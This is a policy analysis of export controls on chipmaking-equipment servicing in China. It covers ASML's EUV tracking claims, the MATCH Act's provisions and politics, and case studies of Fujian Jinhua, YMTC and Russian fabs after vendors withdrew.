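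The American vendors seem to think that service affects their competitive position. US rules prevent them from maintaining certain restricted tools in China, while Dutch and Japanese engineers can still do so. Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials have complained that this puts them at a disadvantage, according to Hindustan Times. A chipmaker choosing between two similar etchers would favour the one whose vendor can still repair it. But the complaint is also lobbying, and the companies would benefit if it led to looser restrictions on them or tighter ones on their competitors.

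### What ASML can see from afar

ASML wrote the Washington document, *No indication of any ASML EUV System in China*, in response to American suspicion that an EUV scanner had reached China. It followed an April 2026 meeting with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. ASML counted 26 decommissioned scanners in addition to the 314 in operation, and said none of them were in China.

The total of 340 fits other published figures. ASML had shipped 181 EUV scanners by the end of 2022 and recorded sales of 92 more in 2024 and 2025. That leaves 67 for 2023 and the first months of 2026, which is close to what its usual rate of 44 to 48 a year would produce. ASML is therefore unlikely to have omitted many machines, but this comparison would not show whether a single scanner was missing, because the dates on which ASML ships a machine and records its sale can differ by months.

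ASML also stated that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV scanners. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* presents this as an ability to track every EUV system in real time, which goes further than the words Bloomberg quoted. ASML can learn from a lost-connectivity alarm that a scanner has stopped communicating, but not whether the customer has unplugged it, the network has failed, or someone has started to take it apart.

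For a scanner in regular use this hardly matters, because ASML's engineers are in the fab and would notice if it disappeared. Their presence is probably a better safeguard than the data connection. Neither helps much with the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably send no data and need no repairs. Anyone trying to obtain EUV parts might well start with those machines. The engineers behind China's EUV prototype reportedly studied components from older machines.

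ASML's last argument was that customers cannot remove, transport or relocate a scanner without its help, because the machines need special handling. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus. ASML was describing a practical difficulty and did not say that any lock prevents a scanner from being moved. The argument is convincing if a thief wants a working machine, but less so if the thief is willing to damage it and study the pieces.

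### The dispute over a scanner in China

Senior US officials, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, replied that ASML had shipped to China specialised equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. If they are right about the transport equipment, ASML's argument about handling is weaker. The officials refused several requests for proof, saying it was too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete EUV scanner in China.

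ASML denied the allegations and said it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The allegations and the denial may both be partly true, because some parts that could be used in an EUV scanner, such as an ordinary pump or cable, might not have been specially designed for one. The allegation about transport equipment is harder to reconcile with the denial, and the only public information on it is the accusation and ASML's response.

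The US government has not acted as if it had firm proof. When Bloomberg asked why it had taken no punitive steps, the officials declined to comment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that any investigation would be a matter for customs and that his government had taken no action over the allegations. Verdict reports that the Commerce Department had not said whether it had evidence, and Gilli and colleagues found that none had become public by late July. Gore-Langton notes that the US had raised similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence. Most of the coverage retells the same Bloomberg article, so the number of outlets that carried the story adds little to its credibility.

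ASML had a motive to reassure Washington, since customers in China provided 29 percent of its 2025 sales. The officials also had a motive to doubt the company, because the administration was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten limits on maintaining tools in China. On the public evidence, China seems unlikely to have a working EUV scanner from ASML, but it is much less certain whether it has parts of one.

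ASML's argument that nobody could run an EUV scanner without its knowledge should carry little weight here. According to Gore-Langton, the company reasons that a scanner needs constant servicing, but this assumes that customers depend on ASML to do it. If Chinese engineers had learned to maintain a scanner by themselves, ASML would have no contact with them either.

### Stopping a machine remotely

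In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV scanners in Taiwan if China invaded, which goes further than detecting that a scanner has stopped. ASML has not publicly explained how this would work.

The simplest design would be a command sent over the data connection. It would act within minutes, but only if it arrived before the occupiers or the fab's own staff disconnected the scanner. Alternatively, the scanner could require a licence that expires unless ASML renews it, so it would stop working even if disconnected. This would give ASML far more control, but it would also worry customers far more, because a network fault or a political dispute could halt their production. Engineers with unlimited time and physical access to the scanner might eventually defeat either kind of software lock.

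ASML's response to Lutnick is weak evidence that its EUV scanners don't depend on an expiring licence. If every scanner needed regular permission to run, the company could have told Washington that a smuggled one would soon be useless. The passages that Bloomberg quoted mention detection and handling instead. The evidence is weak because ASML may have preferred not to advertise such a feature to the chipmakers who buy its machines.

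A remote stop would cut a scanner's availability from around 90 percent to zero at once. If service ended instead, the scanner would run normally the next morning. Its output would then fall over weeks and months as parts wore out, with occasional sudden failures that nobody on site could fix. A government that wanted to halt production during an invasion would therefore need the remote stop. Loss of service would still matter later if the occupiers bypassed the remote stop or reconnected machines that ASML had failed to disable in time.

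A customer who feared a remote stop could disconnect its scanners in advance, but it would lose ASML's remote diagnosis. That loss might be tolerable for a while, since local teams solve most problems themselves. However, ASML would notice the disconnection and could respond by withdrawing its engineers and parts. The scanners would then slowly decline, and the threat of this would help keep customers connected and therefore exposed to a remote stop.

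Bloomberg's 2024 account covered only EUV scanners, so it is not evidence that ASML can remotely disable the immersion DUV machines on which China's advanced fabs rely. As far as anyone has shown, remote disabling would work only on the 314 EUV scanners that make the most advanced chips outside China, and a government seeking to stop production in China would have to use the slower method of withdrawing field service.

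## How export controls reach servicing: legal texts

A government can withdraw field service from a Chinese fab only if it has a law that binds someone who does the work. Governments designed export controls mainly for goods that cross borders, but much servicing doesn't involve crossing a border. A Chinese engineer employed by ASML's Chinese subsidiary can use a part from local stock to repair a scanner that arrived years ago. To stop her, a government has to control the part, the technical information she relies on, her employer or the machine. The United States has tried all four, while the Netherlands and Japan have mostly controlled goods and information.

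### The EUV refusal of 2019

The Dutch government first intervened in 2019, when it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV scanner to China at the last minute. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by an opponent of the act, describes how this happened. The scanner contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself, so Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. After seeing an American intelligence assessment, the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

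This refusal applied to one company and one kind of machine. Servicing was not an issue, because ASML had no EUV scanners in China to maintain. But Chinese chipmakers switched to immersion DUV scanners, which need servicing and which they could still buy freely. According to IO+, they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

### American rules, 2022 to 2024

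The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the US-persons rule in October 2022. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not supply or service equipment at a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even if the equipment contains nothing American. BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, DRAM of 18 nanometres and below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

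The same package required licences for American tools, parts and technology going to those fabs. Together, the two requirements stop Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining tools there. Sending only Chinese employees would not solve the problem, because they would still need American parts and technical information.

ASML could comply with the restriction on US persons much more easily. A Dutch or Chinese citizen who works for ASML is not a US person, so ASML only had to keep its American staff away from the affected fabs. In October 2023, BIS relaxed this restriction by exempting Americans who work for companies based in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

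BIS also claimed authority in 2023 over exports of some of ASML's less advanced immersion scanners to advanced Chinese fabs. A year later the Dutch government extended its own controls to two of these models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. According to Amuse on X, ASML told shareholders in September 2024 that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US for licences to export them. The MATCH Act would apply the same sequence to servicing, with the US imposing a rule and then stepping back once an ally matches it.

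American law also reaches ASML through the American parts in its tools, as Wennink acknowledged in 2024. The Foreign Direct Product Rule goes further, extending American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or in factories that use American equipment. In December 2024 BIS applied a version of this rule to chipmaking tools, including foreign tools that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern tool does. But BIS exempted about 30 partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, the two foreign countries whose vendors matter most. BIS has not substantively updated its chip controls since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

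### Dutch and Japanese licensing

Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners outside the European Union. The controls also cover certain parts, software and technical information, so ASML may need a licence to send a software update or a repair procedure to a Chinese fab. The Dutch government decides licence applications case by case.

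Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and inspection. The rule simplifies exports to about 40 friendly countries. China is not one of them, although the rule does not name it.

Both systems mostly regulate exporters rather than individual engineers, and neither stops a technician who lives in China from using knowledge and parts already there. The two governments have also chosen to let servicing continue. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to maintain tools in Chinese fabs even when they could no longer sell those fabs the same tools.

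Export controls have forced American vendors out of China's advanced fabs, but Tokyo Electron can offer to replace their etching and deposition tools and service the replacements. KLA's inspection tools are harder to replace. The immersion scanners have the fewest alternative suppliers, yet their manufacturer still services them.

### What the MATCH Act counts as servicing

Representative Michael Baumgartner and Senator Pete Ricketts, both Republicans, introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the bill's late-March draft. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is the replacement text that Baumgartner offered in committee a few weeks later.

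Both texts define servicing in the same words. The definition covers work done "in-person or remote", and its examples include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishment, diagnosis, software updates, process adjustments and troubleshooting. The engineer's nationality makes no difference, which closes the main gap in the US-persons rule. The definition also includes training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". Once the restrictions applied, ASML therefore could not prepare a Chinese customer for a cut-off by teaching the customer's technicians to work without its help.

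Spare parts fall under separate clauses on exports. The bill would stop ASML from shipping a new part to a restricted fab, but it would not stop the fab's own technicians from installing a part they had stockpiled.

### Which tools and fabs it covers

The bill works in two ways. The first is a countrywide control on "chokepoint" equipment, which covers tools and components that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. Vendors would need a licence to sell or service this equipment almost anywhere in China. The March draft named every immersion DUV scanner and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. The substitute instead refers to entries on the US control list. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in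 very cold wafers, but kept the ban on immersion scanners.

The second control applies to particular fabs and covers any tool in them that is subject to American law, however old. In both texts it applies to fabs in China that make advanced chips. The March draft also covered every fab run by SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, or the foundry Hua Hong, whatever the fab made. It included fabs that these companies had once owned, and fabs belonging to their partners in joint ventures or research agreements.

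The committee substitute is narrower. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it includes SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only if American end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026. It would still cover a Huawei fab that makes advanced chips, because of what the fab makes, but probably not a Hua Hong fab that makes only older chips. Both texts also cover Chinese toolmakers, which could otherwise buy Western equipment to study or to build their own machines.

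Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. This spares allied chipmakers, but it also means that ASML would keep engineers, spare parts and probably training facilities in China. A restricted fab could try to hire those engineers or obtain those parts illegally.

The substitute lists deep ultraviolet (DUV) light sources among the possible chokepoint components, and it separately restricts exports of all reachable items to covered fabs. These provisions leave less doubt than ChinaTalk suggests when it calls the bill too vague to settle whether two suppliers of DUV light sources, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, could keep delivering lasers to restricted fabs. The main uncertainty is whether Washington would enforce the restrictions against a Japanese supplier.

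### The deadline and the American fallback

Once the bill became law, American officials would have to start asking allied governments to adopt matching controls. The March draft gave the allies 150 days, with one possible extension of 90 days. The committee substitute allows 240 days and an extension of 60. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 under the draft and on 28 August under the substitute, or 27 October with its 60-day extension.

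Chinese fabs would therefore have five to ten months' notice, which they could use to order parts, copy manuals and recruit engineers. Officials would have to describe the steps they had taken against stockpiling before granting an extension, but this requirement does not apply to the initial period.

If an ally did not act in time, the United States would impose the controls itself. The bill would extend US authority to foreign-made tools with any controlled American content, and to tools containing a chip presumed to have been designed or made, even indirectly, with American technology. ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American parts, because it would also have to replace almost every chip in the machine. One method listed in the substitute is removing existing licence exemptions for allied countries, which would undo much of the concession BIS made in 2024.

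The substitute also mentions General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule against servicing an item that one knows was exported illegally. That rule suits smuggled machines but is a poor fit for a scanner that ASML lawfully shipped to China in 2021, which is presumably why the bill also calls for a new licence requirement for servicing.

Washington could enforce these rules by fining ASML or Tokyo Electron, seizing their assets or cutting them off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk. A cutoff would hurt ASML badly, since Cymer makes its light sources in San Diego. Fines are a more believable threat, because a cutoff would also hurt the fabs that depend on ASML's scanners to make chips for American AI companies.

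The controls would end for any ally that adopted matching rules, and would return within 60 days if officials found that the ally had materially weakened its rules. Both House texts expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's argument that the bill would make American controls almost impossible to change seems too strong.

### A ban or a licence requirement

The March draft effectively banned servicing at covered fabs by requiring a licence for any servicing and instructing officials to refuse it. The Senate version does the same, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

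The committee substitute requires a licence for servicing but omits the instruction to refuse applications. However, a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, and that standard is a presumption of denial. An administration could probably cite the text to justify either granting or refusing a licence.

| | March draft | House committee substitute | Senate amendment |
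|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with an unclear standard | Licence, with a policy of denial |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already restricted | SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers |
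| Conditions for acting without an ally | Ally has not matched the controls | Ally has not matched the controls | Also requires that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would do material harm |

The Senate column follows the accounts by Zhang and Amuse on X of the version proposed for the annual defence bill. ChinaTalk describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance. That may have been true when the sponsors introduced them, but it doesn't account for the changes in the committee substitute.

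Congressional negotiators seem to have settled on something closer to the House committee's approach. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, but would not face an outright ban. Congress had not yet released the final text when she wrote, so the standard for granting permission was unknown.

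That standard matters more than whether the rule is a ban or a licence requirement. A licence requirement works like a ban if officials refuse nearly every application, but ASML's engineers stay if officials approve most of them. As a brake, a licence requirement would be easier to adjust than a ban, because Washington could cut off one fab and spare another. It would also be easier to bargain away, because Washington could restore service in return for a concession.

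Permission for engineers might also be of little use without parts. The committee substitute's fallback would prohibit exports of reachable items from a non-compliant ally to covered fabs, even if servicing could be licensed. An ASML engineer could then diagnose a worn-out laser but could not legally import a new one. Since most of ASML's service costs probably go on parts and upgrade hardware, the concession on engineers looks smaller than Eastland's report suggests.

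### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee also adopted a further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote, so the approved version differs somewhat from the substitute described above.

By July, lawmakers were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one on its own. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips and exempt the production of older ones. On 12 November, the chairmen of three House committees jointly called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill.

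On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. In early December 2026 the bill was therefore likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

### The sponsors' case

Ricketts and his co-sponsors argue that the current rules have two weaknesses. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) explains that Chinese companies evade restrictions on named firms through subsidiaries and front companies. It also objects that allied vendors sell and service tools that American vendors may not. A countrywide control addresses the first problem because it applies whichever company appears on the order, and matching controls on allied vendors address the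 second.

Giving vendors a level playing field is a different goal from slowing China down, and does not require it. The United States could also level the field by letting Lam Research and KLA return to Chinese fabs. A licensing system that approved American, Dutch and Japanese applications equally would be fair to vendors but would do little to restrain Chinese chipmaking. The sponsors want both goals, but the compromise on servicing guarantees only equal treatment of vendors.

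Their evidence that the current rules let equipment through is fairly strong. Amuse on X reports that an investigation led by Representative John Moolenaar found that five leading toolmakers from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan nearly tripled their equipment sales to state-owned Chinese firms, from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. This shows that Chinese firms could still buy a great deal of equipment. It is weaker evidence that allied vendors took business from American ones, because the total includes American sales.

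Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes a bolder claim in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. This is plausible for advanced chips made on imported scanners. But Chinese fabs already own hundreds of those scanners, so the strength of his argument over the next few years depends mostly on servicing.

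### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+. The government's main objection is that each country should control its own exports, and it called the bill's reach into foreign companies unacceptable. It prefers to judge licences case by case. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing the bill from passing. If it passes, the Dutch plan to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it.

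Other European leaders have backed the Dutch. UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called the approach coercion, and that EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

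An allied government could go beyond complaining and tell companies on its territory to ignore American restrictions. ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. The Netherlands could in principle do the same with ASML, but it would have less reason to. The MATCH Act mostly threatens the income of a few companies, whereas European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. ASML also depends on American components and would be very reluctant to antagonize Washington.

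Amuse on X argues that the bill would weaken the American negotiating position. If the Dutch offered to stop servicing the best scanners at a few advanced fabs immediately, in return for leniency towards older fabs, the president might want to accept, but the law could oblige him to hold out for controls with the same effect as America's. ChinaTalk suggests that the loss of flexibility could help, because American negotiators could tell their counterparts that Congress had left them no choice. Both effects are real, but the first probably matters more for servicing, where a quick partial cut-off could be more useful than a complete one that gives fabs most of a year to prepare.

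Some American manufacturers oppose the bill too. In October, three trade associations, including SEMI, which represents the chip-equipment industry, urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments to the defence bill. They warned that technical definitions written into law would become outdated and that rigid rules would encourage Chinese substitutes.

### Would it speed up Chinese toolmaking?

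ASML's Roger Dassen made a similar argument in October, saying the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

But this growth happened while ASML was still servicing its machines, so it doesn't show how much a service cut-off would add. The Chinese government already had strong reasons to support domestic toolmakers. A cut-off would give private chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from them, and might also give toolmakers better access to ASML's machines. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the same article expects a Chinese firm to hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart. Helping Chinese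 toolmakers is a serious drawback of the bill, but the restrictions on new sales already push China in the same direction.

The harm to other industries is easier to predict. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV scanners, it could not expand that production. A ban on servicing its existing scanners could hurt customers sooner, because it would threaten the supply of chips they already buy.

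### The revenue at stake

China accounted for either 29.1 or 33 percent of ASML's 2025 sales, depending on the source. Zhang gives the lower figure as a share of total net sales. IO+ applies the higher one to the company's entire €32.7 billion of revenue, but it almost certainly refers to machine sales alone, which came to €24.5 billion. If China bought 33 percent of the machines and accounted for 29.1 percent of all revenue, then its payments for service and upgrades were

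$$0.291 \times 32.7 - 0.33 \times 24.5 \approx 1.4 \text{ billion euros.}$$

ChinaTalk suggests that allied vendors earn as much as 25 percent of their income from servicing tools in China, but for ASML that is roughly the share from service worldwide. Service in China brings in about 4 percent of ASML's revenue, which is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited. The two percentages are therefore consistent if they measure different things.

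IO+ reports that Dassen warned a full servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 figures, the lost revenue would be €4.6–4.9 billion, more than three times what ASML earned from service and upgrades in China. His estimate makes more sense if it includes lost machine sales, either because the bill would ban them or because customers would not buy a scanner that nobody could maintain.

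ASML's exposure to China is also shrinking. China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company expects about 20 percent for the full year. The bill would still be expensive for ASML, but losing the service revenue alone would not threaten its survival. The machine sales that depend on service better explain why ASML opposes the bill.

### How many machines the bill would affect

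Estimates of the number of ASML machines in China range from just over 300 to about 1,400. The lower figures appear to count only immersion DUV scanners. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023, which implies that fabs added at least 170 in about three years. If most of them account for the $13 billion that IO+ reports, the average price was about $75 million, which is typical of an immersion scanner and far too high for most older models.

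The figure of 1,400 probably covers everything ASML has installed in China, including measurement tools and "dry" DUV scanners, which have no water film. Both figures can therefore be correct.

The bill's countrywide control would mainly affect the 340 or so immersion scanners. Its control on particular fabs would also affect the dry scanners and measurement tools in those fabs. The total number of machines affected would be between 340 and 1,400, depending heavily on whether fabs that make only older chips remained on the list.

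### China's countermeasures

In July the Chinese government denounced the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+ reports that China also adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might have to break maintenance agreements to obey American law, and doing so could violate Chinese law.

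These penalties would fall most heavily on companies with staff and property in China, including every vendor with a local service organisation. A vendor might respond by keeping its local engineers working for as long as possible or by asking Washington for a licence, but the penalties could not make a Dutch factory ship a part without an export licence. If Beijing punished ASML severely enough to drive it out, fabs in China, including the foreign-owned ones that the MATCH Act exempts, would lose the service that the decrees are meant to protect.

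China's control of raw materials may give it more leverage. In 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended American restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and issued general licences for several other minerals. If the MATCH Act passes in a form that allows servicing under licence, Beijing could similarly offer minerals in exchange for licences that let ASML's engineers stay.

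## What happened when vendor engineers left: case reports

Vendors have already pulled out of some fabs under earlier restrictions, and these withdrawals are natural experiments in what a service cut-off does. Western vendors left Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, in 2018, and American vendors left Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and other advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. Russian fabs lost legal access to Western tools and parts the same year. Jinhua stopped production within about five months, while YMTC grew and the Russian fabs apparently kept running. This may be because Jinhua's fab was unfinished and the others were already running, but some of the other changes at each fab during the same period could explain the difference equally well.

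### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

The state-backed company Jinhua had built a $6 billion DRAM plant in Jinjiang, China. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department banned exports to it, amid accusations that it had stolen technology from the American memory maker Micron. Applied Materials' staff left the same day, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers. ASML's engineers left within days and abandoned their work on a second production line, although ASML is Dutch and the ban was American. Deliveries of foreign tools stopped, but the Chinese toolmaker Naura kept shipping.

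Jinhua's fab was far from complete. Its pilot line produced 5,000 wafers a month, against a target of 60,000. Jinhua also relied on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing the DRAM technology under a licensing agreement and had sent about 300 engineers.

Accounts of Jinhua's shutdown differ. SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (late November 2018) relays media reports that the line shut down completely once the suppliers left. But Bloomberg reported that month that Jinhua planned to continue production and was seeking equipment in Japan and South Korea. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the Financial Times, later reported that production would halt by March 2019 as imported materials ran out. A gradual halt is more likely, since SemiMedia doesn't name its sources.

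In late 2022 Huawei engineers arrived to help restart the plant, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. Jinhua has since made small batches of low-grade DRAM with Huawei's support, according to the market researcher TrendForce. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* calls Jinhua a "former memory chipmaker" and describes its line as a place where Chinese companies test new tools and materials. The ban therefore ended Jinhua's chance of becoming a large DRAM producer, but four years later China could still use the fab for other purposes.

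Losing UMC might have been enough to stop Jinhua. UMC suspended its research for the company on 31 October and later dissolved its DRAM team, and more than 200 UMC engineers returned to Taiwan. Without a proven process or a partner to develop one, Jinhua would have struggled even if ASML and Lam Research had stayed.

Jinhua is also poor evidence of how quickly tools decline without service, because the reported reason for the halt was a shortage of materials, not broken machines. In the earlier formula for a fab's output, Jinhua had few working tools (a small N), and the ban stopped it from adding more. Nobody learned how far the availability of its existing tools (A) would have fallen.

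### YMTC and other Chinese fabs, 2022

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Within days of the US-persons rule in October 2022, KLA, Lam Research and other suppliers suspended support for tools already installed at YMTC and stopped installing new ones, according to Mezha (2022), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. SupplyChainBrain, also drawing on the Journal, reports that they withdrew dozens of technical staff and paused upgrades. S&P Global reports that Lam Research also removed American engineers from its operations across China, and that KLA stopped servicing lines that made advanced chips.

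American employees of Chinese chipmakers also resigned, including some at YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT, as Evertiq reported at the time. YMTC therefore had to take over the vendors' work just as it was losing some of its own experienced staff.

ASML withdrew much less. It told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, according to Fortune (2024), but its other engineers could still do so. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, written soon after the rule, wrongly assumed that ASML's staff could no longer help at all.

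YMTC would have faced difficulties even if ASML had stayed, because flash makers depend more on good etching tools than on finer lithography. They stack memory cells in layers and have to etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. Lam Research made many of YMTC's tools, and YMTC was soon looking for Chinese-made replacements for crucial parts in them, according to the South China Morning Post.

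YMTC was an established manufacturer that had been in business for six years and had released a 232-layer chip two months before the rule. Tom's Hardware still predicted that YMTC would sooner or later have to scale down, or even stop, if its engineers could not install and repair tools themselves, though the site thought a complete stop unlikely.

Less than four years later, in the second quarter of 2026, YMTC was the world's third-largest supplier of NAND flash by shipments. *Chinese chip firm YMTC enters global top 3 in data-storage chip shipments* (News, 2026) reports that its shipments had grown 22 percent in a year and gives it 14 percent of the world market. *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (Kwon, 2026) gives it 16.5 percent for the same quarter. Both cite the research firm Counterpoint and rank YMTC third. YMTC's two fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month, and it was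 installing tools in a third fab (Evertiq, 2026).

These figures rule out a collapse, but they are weaker evidence about the condition of YMTC's tools. They start in 2025, so they cannot show whether output dipped in the first year or two without American service. Any effect of the withdrawal would have been hard to see anyway, because a slump in demand for flash led YMTC to cut jobs and equipment orders in the same period.

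Flash shipments are also counted in bits, which can grow without more working machines. YMTC now mass-produces 267-layer chips, which have 15 percent more layers than its 2022 generation. If it had switched all its production from the older chip to the newer one in the past year, each wafer would have held roughly 15 percent more data, and 22 percent growth in bits would have required only 6 percent more good wafers (1.22 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.06). YMTC probably didn't switch everything in one year, so this exaggerates the effect. Also, a fab whose etchers were failing in large numbers could hardly have introduced a chip that is harder to make.

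Other Chinese chipmakers also advanced. In 2023, less than a year after the American engineers left, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. According to Maruccia's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*, CXMT could process 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and produced 720,000 in a quarter by the end of 2025. The title compares a monthly figure with a quarterly one, and the actual increase was sixfold.

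CXMT's growth is weaker evidence than YMTC's, because CXMT may have kept more of its access to American vendors. According to a DigiTimes report relayed by TechPowerUp, CXMT was making chips with 18.5-nanometre features in 2024, just outside the 18-nanometre limit in the US rule, so it could expand while technically complying. It has since moved to finer features, so the loophole explains only part of its growth.

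Neither company's success has yet given China a large supply of memory for AI chips. No Chinese manufacturer can make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although CXMT has reportedly begun early production runs. The cause could be missing tools or lack of experience rather than poor servicing. Whatever the cause, a Chinese fab can do well commercially after losing American vendors without adding much to China's compute.

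### Russian fabs, 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European sanctions prohibited sales of ASML's lithography tools and spare parts to Russia. ASML says it sells neither products nor services there. It also says it had sold few tools there even before the sanctions, according to Reuters' *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*. Russian fabs may therefore have had little ASML service to lose, and the main change in 2022 was probably that they could no longer buy parts legally.

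These fabs were old and already running. Mikron, near Moscow, and its Russian competitor Angstrem make chips at 250 to 90 nanometres and still use ASML's PAS 5500 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*. ASML launched the PAS 5500 in 1991. Mikron also qualified a 65-nanometre process in 2020, but how many chips it can make with that process is uncertain, according to The EurAsian Times' *Russia’s Achieves Big Breakthrough In Microchip Manufacturing*.

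Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for Mikron's output since 2022, so the evidence that Russian fabs kept running is indirect. According to The Moscow Times (2024), the Dutch newspaper Trouw found in Russian customs data that small importers had obtained parts for old ASML machines through Chinese intermediaries at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023. Reuters could not independently verify Trouw's findings. Van Gerven (2024) argues in *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces* that these imports suggest Russia has at least one active production line, though he adds that there is "little direct evidence".

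The imports come to about 89 a year. The maintenance they could support depends on the number of machines, which is unclear, according to NL Times' *Russian using old ASML machines to make microchips for weapons*. Twenty machines would each get four or five imported parts a year, and 100 machines would each get fewer than one. These figures treat each import as a single part and leave out anything customs missed, so the actual supply could be much larger.

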